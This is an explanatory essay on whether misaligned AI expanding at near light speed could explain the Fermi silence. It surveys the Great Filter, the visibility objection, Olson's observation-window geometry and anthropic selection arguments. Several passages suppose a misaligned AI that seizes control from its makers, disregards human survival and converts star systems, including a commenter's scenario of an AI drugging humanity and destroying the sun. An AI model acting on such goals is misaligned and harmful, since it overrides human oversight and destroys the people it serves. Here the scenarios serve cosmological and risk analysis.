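# Observer Selection and the Invisibility of AI Expanding at Near Light Speed

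## What is the visibility objection, and what is the reply to it?

Fermi silence is the absence of any confirmed sign of technological life beyond Earth. It is puzzling because the universe is old and has so many stars that some civilization should have had time to spread and become noticeable. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. If civilizations tend to build AI that destroys them and then spreads through space, we should be able to see some of those AIs by now, but astronomers have found none. Some writers conclude that AI cannot be what usually ends civilizations. Others reply that an AI expanding at close to the speed of light gives almost no warning, and that no observers like us remain in the places it has reached. They argue that we should therefore expect to see an empty sky even if such AIs exist.

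### The silence and the Great Filter

Radio signals are only a small part of what is missing if advanced life exists. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that advanced life would use matter and energy wherever it found them, and that the results would be visible. Solar collectors built from a star's asteroids could catch enough of its light to change how the star looks from far away. Within a million years of arriving, colonists might enclose stars or take them apart. Yet nothing has dismantled Jupiter, and astronomers can explain nearby stars and distant galaxies well by physical processes with no purpose behind them.

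Hanson inferred that something makes it very unlikely for dead matter to become a lasting civilization that expands visibly, and named this obstacle the Great Filter. Hanson sketched a path of nine steps: the right kind of star system, a molecule that can reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present position, and a "colonization explosion". At least one of these steps must be far harder than it looks.

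How much harder is something one can estimate. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance, per unit of volume, that an expansion has started in a given spot by time *t* after the Big Bang. To look far away is to look back in time, so a place *t* light-years from us counts only for what had happened there *t* years ago. Adding up the spherical shells around us gives the expected number of expansions that should have reached us:

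*N* = ∫ 4π*t*² *F*(*T* − *t*) d*t*, taken from 0 to *T*,

where *T* is the age of the universe less a million years. Nothing has reached us, so *N* cannot be much more than one. If the chance builds up steadily over time, it follows that the odds of any one star giving rise to an expansion are not much better than one in 10²², roughly one over the number of stars in the visible universe.

The calculation gives the size of the filter but not its place on the path. If the hard steps lie behind us, in the origin of life or of complex cells, humanity has already been lucky and its prospects may be good. If those steps were easy, nearly every civilization that gets as far as we have must fail afterwards, and we should expect to fail too. Hanson thought the hard steps were probably biological. But if the filter is late, something must stop almost every civilization at our stage, and misaligned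 AI looks at first like a good candidate.

A misaligned AI (older texts call it unfriendly AI, or UFAI) pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. The fear is that it will become far more capable than people in every field, take control from them, and have no use for their survival. More matter and energy make almost any goal easier to reach, even one unrelated to space, so an AI that has put its own planet and star to use has a reason to go on to the next star. An expansionist AI is one that spreads in this way without a planned limit, converting what it reaches to its own use.

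### The visibility objection

That reason to expand is what spoils the candidate. In a blog post about disasters that might lie ahead of us, Hanson added in brackets that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". The remark caught the eye of Gregory Lewis, who turned it into a full argument on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and the risks of AI. Lewis (2012), in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, reasoned along these lines:

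1. Suppose that misaligned AI is the main part of the Great Filter. Then many civilizations have reached our stage, and most of them have fallen to an AI of their own making.
2. An AI able to overpower its makers would usually go on to expand.
3. Such an expansion would visibly change the stars and galaxies it reached.
4. We should therefore see expansions under way, unless one of them had already destroyed us.
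5. We see none, and we are still here.
6. So misaligned AI is not the main part of the Great Filter.

The visibility objection does not show that AI is safe, as Lewis said. A planet might have one chance in a googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros) of ever producing intelligent life, while intelligent life has one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of powerful AI. AI would then kill nine in ten civilizations but account for almost none of the filter.

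The visibility objection implies that the more confident you are that the Great Filter lies ahead, the less of the danger you should attribute to AI, because whatever stops other civilizations leaves no expanding machine behind. If you are confident that AI is the main danger, you should think that few civilizations get as far as ours. An August 2014 LessWrong post stated this choice in its title, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. Miller (2018) brought the idea to the journals in *When two existential risks are better than one*, which treats the Great Filter and unfriendly AI as "anti-correlated" risks and builds Bayesian models for someone who has evidence of both but knows that at most one can be real. Lewis republished the essay as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) without changing the argument.

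Katja Grace had reached a similar conclusion two years before Lewis by a different argument. Grace (2010), in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, pointed out that a disaster can destroy humanity without blocking the path to space colonization. A superintelligent AI would presumably be better at colonizing space than people are, so it could destroy us and still complete Hanson's nine steps. Grace applied this to the self-indication assumption, a rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Under this rule, filters ahead of us are more likely, but AI is not one of them, so people who accept the rule should worry less about AI, relative to the other risks, than they otherwise would. Grace's argument depends on what counts as a filter, not on what we observe in the sky. Whether misaligned AI could count as a filter after all is a separate question, and the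 reply below addresses only the claim that we ought to have seen signs of AI expansion.

Some readers doubted that a misaligned AI would expand. A commenter on the 2014 post suggested that the most likely accident is a failed attempt at a safe AI, and that an early prototype would probably have goals confined to its own planet. A commenter on Lewis's post imagined an AI ordered to keep everyone on Earth happy for as long as the sun lasts. It drugs the population into bliss, works out how to blow up the sun, and switches itself off, having fulfilled its orders. Someone replied that an AI trying to be certain of success would send out probes anyway, in case something went wrong. That reply is plausible but not conclusive. Still, the visibility objection can hold even if many misaligned AIs never expand. If misaligned AI is the main filter, there must have been a great number of them, and even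 a small share of expanding ones would be enough to leave visible signs in the sky.

It is less clear how many people held the view under attack. One reader in the same thread asked who had seriously argued that AI explains the silence. The commenter who had been treating this as a view people held looked for an example and found nobody. Another reader then pointed to the writer George Dvorsky and to Wikipedia's article on the Fermi paradox, which listed "a badly programmed super-intelligence" among the possible causes.

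### The past light cone

The reply depends on what we can see, and news sent by post is a fair model of that. Suppose all your news comes by letter. A letter from a town ten days away describes the town as it was ten days ago. If an army left there last week, no letter about it can have reached you yet, however carefully you read your mail. If the army moves almost as fast as the post, the letter will arrive only shortly before the soldiers.

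Nothing travels faster than light, so we can't learn of a distant event before light from it could reach us. Our past light cone is the set of all places and times from which light could have reached us by now. It includes the recent past of nearby stars but only the distant past of remote galaxies. Fifty million years ago, machines could have overrun a galaxy 100 million light-years away, and it would still look untouched from Earth for another 50 million years.

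Hanson's 1998 essay already assumed that expansions would move at close to light speed, limited its conclusion to our past light cone, and allowed that there might be others outside it. So both sides can agree that the part of the universe we see contains no expansion, but they disagree about what we can infer from that. Hanson bases his estimate of one in 10²² on the fact that no expansion has arrived here. If arrival puts an end to observers like us, then everyone able to make the estimate will start from that same fact, however many expansions there are elsewhere.

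### The selection reply

The earliest known version of the argument is Daniel Varga's 2008 comment on Shtetl-Optimized, the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It drew little notice. The argument appeared again in 2012, in the discussion under Lewis's post, where a reader asked what would follow if civilizations expanded at the speed of light once they had built powerful AI. Observers do not arise on planets that have already been consumed for resources, so we must be outside the region that any expansion has reached. If an expansion travels almost as fast as its own light, that light has probably not reached us either, and we see nothing. The reader calculated that a probe crossing the galaxy at 99.9% of light speed would arrive only about a hundred years behind its own light.

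That reader made a broader claim than the dispute about misaligned AI required. Even if every civilization came through the arrival of AI safely and then expanded, the sky would look just as empty, because the argument depends only on the speed of the expansion, not on who controls it.

Another participant compared Lewis's reasoning to dismissing the danger of giant asteroids because we have never seen one wipe us out. The comparison is only partly apt, because asteroids also hit uninhabited worlds and leave craters, which is how we know about the impacts. A slow expansion would similarly leave half-converted galaxies that outsiders could study for millions of years. Only a very fast expansion arrives so soon after its own light that hardly anyone has time to see it. Others in the thread were unconvinced for a different reason. They argued that if expansions keep filling the universe, most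 civilizations that see an empty sky should have lived much earlier than we do.

Aaronson (2021), *Once we can see them, it's too late*, brought the reply to a larger audience. Aaronson supposes that ten million years after acquiring technology, a civilization has wiped itself out, settled into a quiet steady state, or pushed its means of spreading to the limits of physics. In the last case, it would look from outside like a sphere growing at nearly the speed of light. We could detect the sphere only between the arrival of its outermost light and the arrival of the sphere itself, a tiny stretch of cosmic history. Given that no sphere has reached us yet, it is unsurprising that we do not live in that stretch. Aaronson was explaining a new mathematical model of expanding civilizations by Robin Hanson, whose remark about visible super-AI had started the 2012 argument. Varga pointed out the 2008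 comment to Aaronson, who credited it and admitted that he had probably read it at the time and thought little of it.

In May 2023, the LessWrong post *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* still accepted the older objection for expansion at or below light speed. It tried to avoid the objection by considering faster-than-light travel, which would remove even the brief warning.

The selection reply needs four premises. Here, a human-stage civilization is a technological civilization, like ours, that has not yet expanded beyond its home system and does not live in a region that another civilization has expanded into.

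1. Expansions move at close to the speed of light.
2. An expansion is therefore visible from outside for only a short time before it arrives.
3. Observers like us exist only where no expansion has arrived.
4. Expansions are rare enough to have left room for us.

If all four hold, a human-stage civilization should expect to see an empty sky even if civilizations like it regularly end in expansionist AI. The empty sky is then weak evidence against that outcome.

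The fourth premise fits badly with the supposition the reply is meant to defend, that misaligned AI is the main filter. If it is, civilizations at our stage are common, and so are the expansions that follow them. But the Milky Way is only about 100,000 light-years across, so an expansion that began anywhere in it a million years ago, at close to light speed, would have reached Earth long before anyone here could write. One of the first commenters on Aaronson's essay complained that the puzzle about our own galaxy therefore remained. For the Milky Way, that is right, because a short warning explains why we have not seen an expansion coming, but not why none has arrived in billions of years. The following sections test the premises in turn, beginning with how short the warning would be.

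## How long would a near-light-speed expansion be visible before it arrived?

The warning lasts for as long as an expansion lags behind its own light. Suppose that an AI starts to expand from a star *D* light years away, and treat space for now as static. Light from the start of the expansion takes *D* years to reach us. The frontier moves at a fraction *v* of light speed, stops included, so it takes *D*/*v* years. The observation window, the time between the first light and the arrival, is the difference:

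*W* = *D*/*v* − *D* = *D*(1 − *v*)/*v* years.

At 0.99c (99% of light speed), 99% of the time between start and arrival has passed before anyone at our end can see anything.

| Expansion speed | From 100,000 light years | From 2.5 million light years | From a billion light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 100,000 years | 2.5 million years | 1 billion years |
| 0.9c | 11,000 years | 280,000 years | 110 million years |
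| 0.99c | 1,010 years | 25,000 years | 10 million years |
| 0.999c | 100 years | 2,500 years | 1 million years |

The Milky Way is roughly a hundred thousand light years wide, and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away. The last column matters most for the selection reply, because theorists expect any visible expansion to be very far away. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, puts the typical distance at around a billion light years.

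These windows are short compared with the age of the universe but long compared with human history. Ten million years is less than a thousandth of the age of the universe, but it is longer than the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A civilization inside such a window would have had the expansion visible in its sky since before it could write. Among the cases in the table, only an expansion that starts 100,000 light years away and moves at 0.99c or faster would be visible for about a thousand years or less before it arrived.

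A civilization that saw such an expansion coming could also respond. The physicist Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, asked what happens if the observers start their own expansion, at the same speed, on the day the first light arrives. If the starting points are a distance *D* apart and both frontiers move at a fraction *v* of light speed, the first frontier is by then (1 − *v*)*D* away, and the two meet halfway across that gap. At 0.99c, with 3 billion light years between the starting points, the observers can expand 15 million light years toward the other civilization, and farther in other directions. Olson found that above a certain speed, a higher common speed leaves the observers with less space in total, because it helps the side with the head start more.

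Stops can affect how long an expansion is visible before it arrives more than cruising speed does. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, considers spacecraft that coast between galaxies for millions of years and then spend one to ten thousand years at each galaxy, copying themselves. If the ships fly at 0.999c and pause for 10,000 years after every million light years, their average speed drops to about 0.989c. For an expansion that starts a billion light years away, this increases the warning time from 1 million years to 11 million.

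*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) considers vessels so fast that one year passes on board for every ten thousand outside. A vessel crossing the Milky Way at this constant speed would arrive less than four hours after the light from its departure. A one-day stop along the way would add 24 hours to that warning.

### Why the near side seems to outrun light

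To someone watching during the window, the near edge of the expansion appears to cover all *D* light years in *W* years. Its apparent speed is therefore *D*/*W*, or *v*/(1 − *v*) times the speed of light. An expansion at 0.5c appears to approach at light speed, one at 0.9c at nine times light speed, and one at 0.99c at 99 times light speed.

*Pair Events in Superluminal Optics* (2017) explains the effect with a row of bulbs that flash as a projectile passes them. If the bulbs are a light year apart and the projectile travels at 0.99c, it passes a bulb ten light years from the observer and, 1.01 years later, the next one, nine light years away. The second flash has one light year less to travel, so it reaches the observer only 0.01 years, or about four days, after the first. The projectile therefore appears to cross a light year in about four days.

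This breaks no law of physics, because no object or signal has outrun light. The two flashes the observer compared took different lengths of time to arrive. The faster the projectile moves, the closer together the flashes arrive. At light speed, they would all arrive with the projectile, and nothing would be visible beforehand.

Astronomers know the effect from jets of matter that some galaxies shoot out. *Gamow's bicycle*, a paper on how fast-moving bodies look, mentions reports of apparent speeds from two to thirty times that of light. A body coming straight at the observer appears to move faster than light once its true speed passes half the speed of light.

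The far side of an expansion would seem slower, receding from us at an apparent speed of *v*/(1 + *v*). This never exceeds half the speed of light, the limit that Berlet, McKeon and colleagues (2011) derive for receding bodies in *The Apparent Velocity and Acceleration of Relativistically Moving Objects*. A spherical expansion therefore looks stretched towards us. *Constraints of Perception and Cognition in Relativistic Physics* shows the outline of an object expanding at 0.8c as an ellipse. The outline is more complicated when an expansion is large compared with its distance. Olson gives the exact shape, which consists of every point whose distance from the origin divided by *v*, plus its distance from us, equals the time since the expansion began.

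### The past saturation cone

The same reasoning applies to expansions from any distance. Light emitted *t* years ago has had time to reach us from anywhere within *t* light years, but an expansion that began then, at a fraction *v* of light speed, has had time to reach us only if it started within *vt* light years. The spheres of radius *t* light years for all past times together make up our past light cone, and the spheres of radius *vt* light years make up the past saturation cone. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson, 2018) draws the saturation cone inside the light cone, with their tips meeting here and now.

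An expansion that began inside the past saturation cone would already be here. One that began outside the past light cone has not arrived, and we cannot see it. We can see an expansion that has not yet reached us only if it began between the two cones.

That gap is narrow when *v* is high. At any past moment the spheres have radii *t* and *vt*, so the gap between them makes up 1 − *v*³ of the light cone's volume. That is 87.5% at 0.5c, 27% at 0.9c, 3% at 0.99c and 0.3% at 0.999c. For an expansion at 0.99c, the gap a billion years ago was a shell 10 million light years thick around a sphere with a radius of 990 million light years. The shell's thickness is 1% of the outer radius, but it contains 3% of the volume because a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius.

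The share is the same at every past moment. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) assumes that expansions are equally likely to begin anywhere in space. Under that assumption, the expected number we can see is 1 − *v*³ times the expected number that begin in the whole light cone, whether most begin early or late in cosmic history. The chance of seeing an expansion also depends on how often they begin.

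If expansions travel at 0.99c, looking at the sky can rule them out in only 3% of the volume of our past light cone, not all of it as the visibility objection assumes. Any expansion that began in the other 97% would already have reached us. We know that none did only because nothing has arrived here, which is true for every human-stage civilization.

The narrow gap hides only expansions that keep going. A civilization or an AI that filled one galaxy and then stopped could have begun deep inside the past saturation cone and still be visible today, so we could see such galaxies anywhere in our past light cone. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, doubts that there are many, arguing that anything able and willing to fill a galaxy has the means and the motive to go on to the next. This argument depends on behaviour and gets no support from the geometry.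 If such single-galaxy civilizations or AIs were much more common than expansions that keep going, the selection reply could not explain why we see none of them.

### Expanding space

Space stretches while light and frontiers cross it, and over billions of light years the effect is too large to ignore. Cosmologists account for it by using comoving distance and conformal time. Comoving distance is distance with the stretching divided out. It is usually defined to equal the ordinary distance today, so two galaxies that move apart only because space stretches keep the same comoving distance. Conformal time divides each short interval of ordinary time by the scale factor *a*, the size of the universe at that moment relative to its size today. When the universe was half its present size, a million years of ordinary time counted as two million years of conformal time.

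In these units, light covers one comoving light year per conformal year, just as in static space. A frontier covers *v* comoving light years in the same time if it keeps a constant speed *v* relative to the galaxies it passes. The assumption of constant speed needs an argument, because a probe coasting through expanding space gradually loses speed relative to its surroundings.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the model Aaronson was explaining, compares a frontier to an aeroplane rather than a thrown ball. An aeroplane's speed relative to the surrounding air depends on its drag and engine power, however it took off. A frontier's speed is likewise reset each time the civilization stops, gathers local resources and sets off again. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and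 Ord, 2021) also assumes that each hop between galaxies resets the speed.

The formulas for the window, the apparent speed and the share 1 − *v*³ all still hold with comoving distances and conformal times. Only the conversion back to ordinary years changes the answers, and the change is very small for fast expansions. The correction is less than 0.1% for a window of 10 million years that opens today, and about 4% for the billion-year window at 0.5c.

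Expanding space also makes it possible to see an expansion that never reaches us. Because the stretching of space is accelerating, light that leaves today can travel at most about 16.7 billion comoving light years, by Olson's figures, and a frontier that leaves today at a fraction *v* of light speed can cover only *v* times that distance. If an expansion began today at 0.5c from 10 billion light years away, its light would eventually reach us but its frontier would not.

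This exception hardly matters at the near-light speeds that the selection reply assumes. Olson thinks we are unlikely to see an expansion more than about 8 billion light years away, because we see places that distant as they were before conditions allowed advanced life. Any expansion now visible within that distance would eventually reach us if it moved faster than roughly a third of light speed, unless another expansion blocked it.

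### How large it would look

An expansion first appears as a point and then grows. Let *φ* be the angle between its centre and its rim in our sky, *D* the comoving distance to its origin, and *X* the conformal time since it began. The formula in Olson's paper on visible size then simplifies to

cos *φ* = [*v*²*X* + √((1 − *v*²)(*D*² − *v*²*X*²))] / *D*.

At first light, *X* equals *D*, so cos *φ* is 1 and the expansion has no apparent width. When the frontier arrives, *X* equals *D*/*v*, the square root is zero, and cos *φ* equals *v*. At 0.99c, *φ* is then about 8 degrees, so the expansion covers only half a per cent of the sky when it reaches the observer. A very slow expansion would cover almost half the sky when it arrived. The fast one looks smaller because light from the parts of the frontier off to either side has not yet reached the observer.

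| Expansion speed | Share of the light cone where a visible expansion can begin | Share of the sky it covers on arrival | Average share of the sky for a visible expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 87.5% | 25% | 1.8% |
| 0.9c | 27% | 5% | 0.75% |
| 0.99c | 3% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| 0.999c | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.008% |

The averages in the last column follow from the formulas in Olson's back-of-the-envelope paper, assuming expansions are rare enough not to overlap in the sky. They are much lower than the sizes on arrival because most of the growth comes late. Halfway through its window, an expansion at 0.99c covers only about 0.04% of the sky.

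Even so, these expansions would look large by the standards of astronomy. The full moon covers about 0.0005% of the sky, so even the smallest figure in the table equals about sixteen full moons. Olson worked through 27 scenarios with speeds from 0.1c to 0.9c. In every scenario where one could expect to see an expansion, the typical size of the nearest was between 0.1% and 10% of the sky. Hanson and colleagues likewise found that a visible expansion would very rarely be too small to see with the naked eye. Small size is therefore a poor explanation for why we haven't seen one, though whether we would recognise the change in its galaxies is a separate question.

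### When the visible change comes late

So far we have assumed that a galaxy changes its appearance as soon as the frontier arrives. But the first probes might be too small to see from a distance, and they would need time to multiply before they altered many stars. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, therefore separates the front of arriving probes from a second front of visible change, which follows after a delay *T*.

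In static space, if the home galaxy changes visibly only *T* years after the expansion starts, the first light showing the change arrives *T* years later than it would have without the delay, but the probes arrive at the same time. The warning window shrinks from *W* to *W* − *T*, and if *T* is longer than *W*, the probes arrive without warning. The delay need not be extreme for this to happen. In Olson's estimates of how many civilizations should be visible, 10 million years is ample time to colonize a galaxy, and the entire window for an expansion at 0.99c from a billion light years away is also 10 million years.

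However, observers might survive the probes' arrival. If they survive until their own galaxy is converted, they have another *T* years, and the time from first light to their end is again *W*. How much a delay helps the selection reply therefore depends on when an expansion eliminates the observers in its path.

In expanding space even this longer window can disappear. If someone walks along a row of houses and leaves an alarm clock at each, set to ring an hour later, the ringing travels down the row at walking pace. If the whole row stretches during that hour, the ringing travels faster than the walker did, although each clock still goes off at its set time. Similarly, the front of visible change moves at the probes' speed *v* multiplied by *a*(*t*)/*a*(*t* − *T*), the factor by which space has grown during the delay *T*. If this speed exceeds that of light, the front stays ahead of the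 light it gives off, and the first change anyone sees is in their own neighbourhood. Relativity allows this because the probes, which carry the instructions, never travel faster than light.

Olson calls the conditions for this rather extreme. When the universe was 7.5 billion years old, about the earliest date for civilizations in the model, a delay of half a billion years would have required probes at about 0.95c. It is harder today because space now grows by a smaller proportion in the same time. The same delay would now require about 0.966c. Probes at 0.99c would need a delay of about 145 million years, and probes at 0.999c about 15 million.

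In the back-of-the-envelope paper, Olson ignores the delay for most purposes, since even 100 million years, an extremely long time to colonize a galaxy, would change the speed of the visible front by less than 1%. That is a fair simplification at 0.5c, but at 0.999c the front is only about 0.1% slower than light, so a change of less than 1% could still be larger than that gap.

In one of Olson's worked examples, probes travel at 0.94c, with a delay of 800 million years. Until the universe is about 11.5 billion years old, the visible front moves faster than light, and no one outside an expansion can see any sign of one. By the present day, expansions have converted 98.8% of the universe's volume but are visible from only 2.5% of the remaining space.

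## Why would observers like us exist only outside the expansion?

In Olson's example, expansions have converted almost the whole universe, yet nearly everyone still outside them sees an empty sky. This can explain our empty sky only if people like us could not be living inside an expansion, which is the third premise of the selection reply.

### Selection effects

Suppose you catch a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches, using a net that small fish can slip through. You can't conclude from this catch that the pond has no small fish. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom borrows this example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington and applies the same reasoning to observers. All our data come from places where observers can exist, and the bias this creates is called an observation selection effect.

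The fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves easily. However rarely it evolves, anyone who asks how easily it does will live on a planet where it did, or descend from people who lived on one. Bostrom imagines asking every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. They would all say yes, so we would learn nothing from their answers about how often planets produce it.

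If expansions leave no civilizations at our stage in the regions they reach, then every such civilization will find that no expansion has reached it. If one had reached Earth, nobody here would be recording an empty sky. This is true whether expansions have taken a thousandth of the universe or nearly all of it.

### Destroying observers and preventing them

An expansion can remove observers by destroying those who already exist or by taking over their planet before they evolve. The second accounts for almost the whole effect, although people who picture a hostile AI arriving tend to think of the first. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and astronomers have been studying other galaxies for about a century. If an expansion had arrived at a random moment in Earth's history, the chance of its arriving in that century would be about one in 45 million. The chance of its arriving at any time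 in our species' history, which spans roughly 300,000 years, would be about one in 15,000. The machines would most likely have found nothing more advanced than microbes.

An AI can prevent a civilization from arising without being hostile to it. If the AI dismantles a lifeless planet, it may never learn who would have evolved there. An AI that holds a galaxy for five billion years prevents every civilization that would have arisen there in that time.

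Olson's *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* expresses this in a formula. Let *f*(*t*) be the rate at which expansions begin at time *t*, per unit of volume, and let *V*(*t*′, *t*) be the volume that an expansion begun at *t*′ has filled by time *t*. The fraction of the universe still untouched is then

*g*(*t*) = exp[−∫ *f*(*t*′) *V*(*t*′, *t*) d*t*′].

The integral adds up the volumes of all the expansions as if they never overlapped, and the exponential corrects for the overlaps. The share of space still untouched is 37% when the total equals the volume of the universe and 0.7% when it is five times that volume.

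Olson assumes that human-stage civilizations would arise with the same timing as expansions if nothing prevented them. Since they can arise only in untouched galaxies, the number appearing at time *t* is proportional to *f*(*t*)*g*(*t*). As the universe fills up, *g* drops towards zero and almost no new human-stage civilizations appear, even though the formula doesn't include the killing of existing ones.

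*Life-hostile conditions in the early universe…* (2017) argues that exploding stars and other dangers to early life can raise the estimate of how many civilizations are visible today, although one would expect them to lower it. Expansions that began early have had the most time to reach us and prevent us from evolving. If early dangers stopped most of them, expansions could have begun more often since then without making our existence unlikely, and we might still see these recent ones approaching. The effect disappears if advanced life stays at home and displaces nobody.

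### The diagram

Hanson and colleagues illustrate the selection effect with a diagram that has one dimension of space on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical. The past light cone and the past saturation cone appear as two triangles whose tips meet at our own place and date, with the saturation cone inside the light cone. Aliens who started expanding anywhere in the inner triangle would have spread over our location by now. In the paper's words, they "would be here now instead of us", so nobody like us would exist to look back at their expansion.

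In the paper's computer model, Hanson and colleagues scatter up to 100 million possible starting points for civilizations at random through space and time, with later dates more likely than earlier ones. They go through these from the earliest onwards and delete every point that an earlier expansion would already have reached. Every remaining civilization arose where no expansion had yet reached, so none can treat that fact about itself as luck that needs explaining.

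### If the AI leaves observers alive

An expansionist AI might not remove everyone. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI could take nearly all the rest and still leave the planet its daylight. It might do so to study other minds, or because its makers gave it a rule against harming them. *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture* suggests that advanced civilizations would even seed promising planets with life, much as we plant trees, and that our own civilization could lie inside a larger one without knowing it.

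In Hanson and colleagues' model, an expansion by definition changes the look of the space it controls. They accept that new civilizations might arise inside that space, but say these should clearly see where they are, and leave them out to keep the model relevant to what humans observe. We see no such changes, so we already know we are not one of these civilizations.

These civilizations still matter to the selection reply. Suppose expansions fill 90% of the universe and civilizations as young as ours arise just as often inside them as outside. Nine in ten would then see a sky that AIs had rebuilt. A natural-looking sky like ours would be ten times less likely than in a universe without expansions, so it would be evidence against this picture. But if the AIs spare only one such civilization in a thousand, fewer than 1% of young civilizations live inside an expansion, and a natural-looking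 sky is almost as likely as it would be without expansions. The selection reply therefore still works if the third premise has a few exceptions, but not if AIs preserve young civilizations as a general policy.

If observers inside the expansion cannot tell that they are inside it, they may see just what we see. According to the zoo hypothesis, which dates from the 1970s, advanced aliens avoid contact so that younger civilizations can develop undisturbed. Under the novelist Stephen Baxter's planetarium hypothesis of 2001, the empty sky is an illusion. In the discussion under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, one commenter suggested that most species like ours might live inside the territory of an older species' AI, which lets them get as far as we have but forbids them to colonize galaxies. The commenter hoped that the real explanation was that civilizations are rare for some hidden reason.

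The usual objection to the zoo hypothesis, that a single dissident group could break the silence, has less force against one AI that controls the whole region and has no dissidents. But an AI that leaves the surrounding stars alone is not expansionist in the sense used here, and one that consumes them must fake their light for every telescope its captives build (the planetarium hypothesis). Hanson and colleagues reject the zoo hypothesis by assumption, and no observation of the sky could refute a perfect fake. If the sky is faked, however, it looks empty because someone is hiding things from us, and the speed of the expansion does not explain it. Both hypotheses are therefore alternatives to the selection reply and do not support it.

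### The firing squad

Our survival may be evidence about expansions even if they leave nobody behind. The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds himself alive after all the marksmen fire. He could not have found himself dead, so there is an observation selection effect, but he should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

Leslie was writing about the constants of physics, which appear to lie in the narrow range that permits life. Some people see this as evidence of a designer. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that, given that we exist, the constants must permit life whether or not there is a designer, so observing that they do favours neither side. By the same reasoning, the prisoner learns nothing about the marksmen from his survival.

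The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* describes the replies to Sober. Jonathan Weisberg accepted that if we exist, the constants must be right, and said that this conditional captures the whole selection effect. He argued that Sober, by adding "we exist" to the background, had assumed the fact whose significance was in dispute. Matthew Kotzen proposed counting information about how we came to make the observation as part of the evidence. Sober answered his critics in 2009, but the dispute continues. *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* argues that five objections fail, including the one from observation bias.

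Research on natural disasters offers a closer parallel to expanding AI. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that we systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that are incompatible with observers, because our own past cannot contain one. An earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Bostrom claimed that if observers take at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, Earth's survival so far cannot rule out that the average cosmic neighbourhood is sterilized as often as once every thousand years.

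Thomas (2024) rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* and returns to the example of the fishing net. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its wide holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Thomas argues that we should reason from the evidence we have, including the fact that we are here to consider it. The fact that we could not have had other evidence makes no difference in itself.

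To show this, Thomas imagines a Martian whose existence does not depend on what happens to Earth. She knows Earth's history and wants to estimate how often expansions arrive. If they come once every billion years on average, Earth had a chance of about 1% of going 4.5 billion years without one. If they come once every ten billion years, the chance was 64%. Earth's record should make her favour the lower rate by a factor of nearly 60. An astronomer on Earth has the same record. Thomas argues that the astronomer knows only one thing the Martian does not, "I am the one on Earth", and that this has no bearing on how often expansions arrive.

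The weak point in applying this to expansions is that the Martian chose Earth before she looked at its record. Thomas illustrates the difficulty with another example, in which a researcher seeks out ten people who have reached 100 on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but that is little evidence for the diet, because the researcher went looking for survivors. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had lived to 100, it would have been good evidence. The question is whether Earth is more like the centenarians or the young people picked at random.

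In Thomas's argument, Earth is like the people picked at random. Bostrom's treatment of the origin of life suggests the opposite. In a large enough universe, some civilization would escape the expansions however often they occur, and "our planet" means whichever one we turned out to be on. Other philosophers, among them Ian Hacking and Roger White, insist that we should ask about this particular planet, which was more likely to stay untouched if expansions are rare. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, two rules for reasoning about one's own place among all observers, give different answers. The firing squad case shows that "we could not have observed anything else" is not enough, though it does not settle the matter. Defenders of the selection reply must add that there would have been survivors somewhere in any case, and that our evidence is only that we are among them.

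### What the selection effect cancels

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *N* be the number of expansions that we would expect to begin in our past light cone. Like Olson, assume that they begin independently of one another and are equally likely anywhere in space. A share *v*³ of the light cone lies inside the past saturation cone, so the chance that no expansion has reached us is exp(−*v*³*N*). Given that none has, the chance that we see none is exp(−(1 − *v*³)*N*). Here are the results when *N* is 3:

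| Expansion speed | Chance that none has reached us | Chance that we see none, if none has reached us | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 69% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.9c | 11% | 44% | 5% |
| 0.99c | 5% | 91% | 5% |

The last column is the same at every speed because an untouched planet under an empty sky requires that no expansion began anywhere in our past light cone. Speed only changes which of the two is improbable: the empty sky if expansions are slow, or the untouched planet if they are fast. A skeptical commenter on Lewis's post made this point in 2012 without the arithmetic, arguing that colonization would have prevented our observations just as surely as a visible wave of colonists would have.

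The selection reply sets the first column aside. Whoever asks the question belongs to a human-stage civilization, and no human-stage civilization lives inside an expansion, so we should not be surprised that no expansion has overrun us. The selection effect removes only that surprise. For someone who follows Thomas, even the first column counts, and high speed does not protect the hypothesis that expansions are common.

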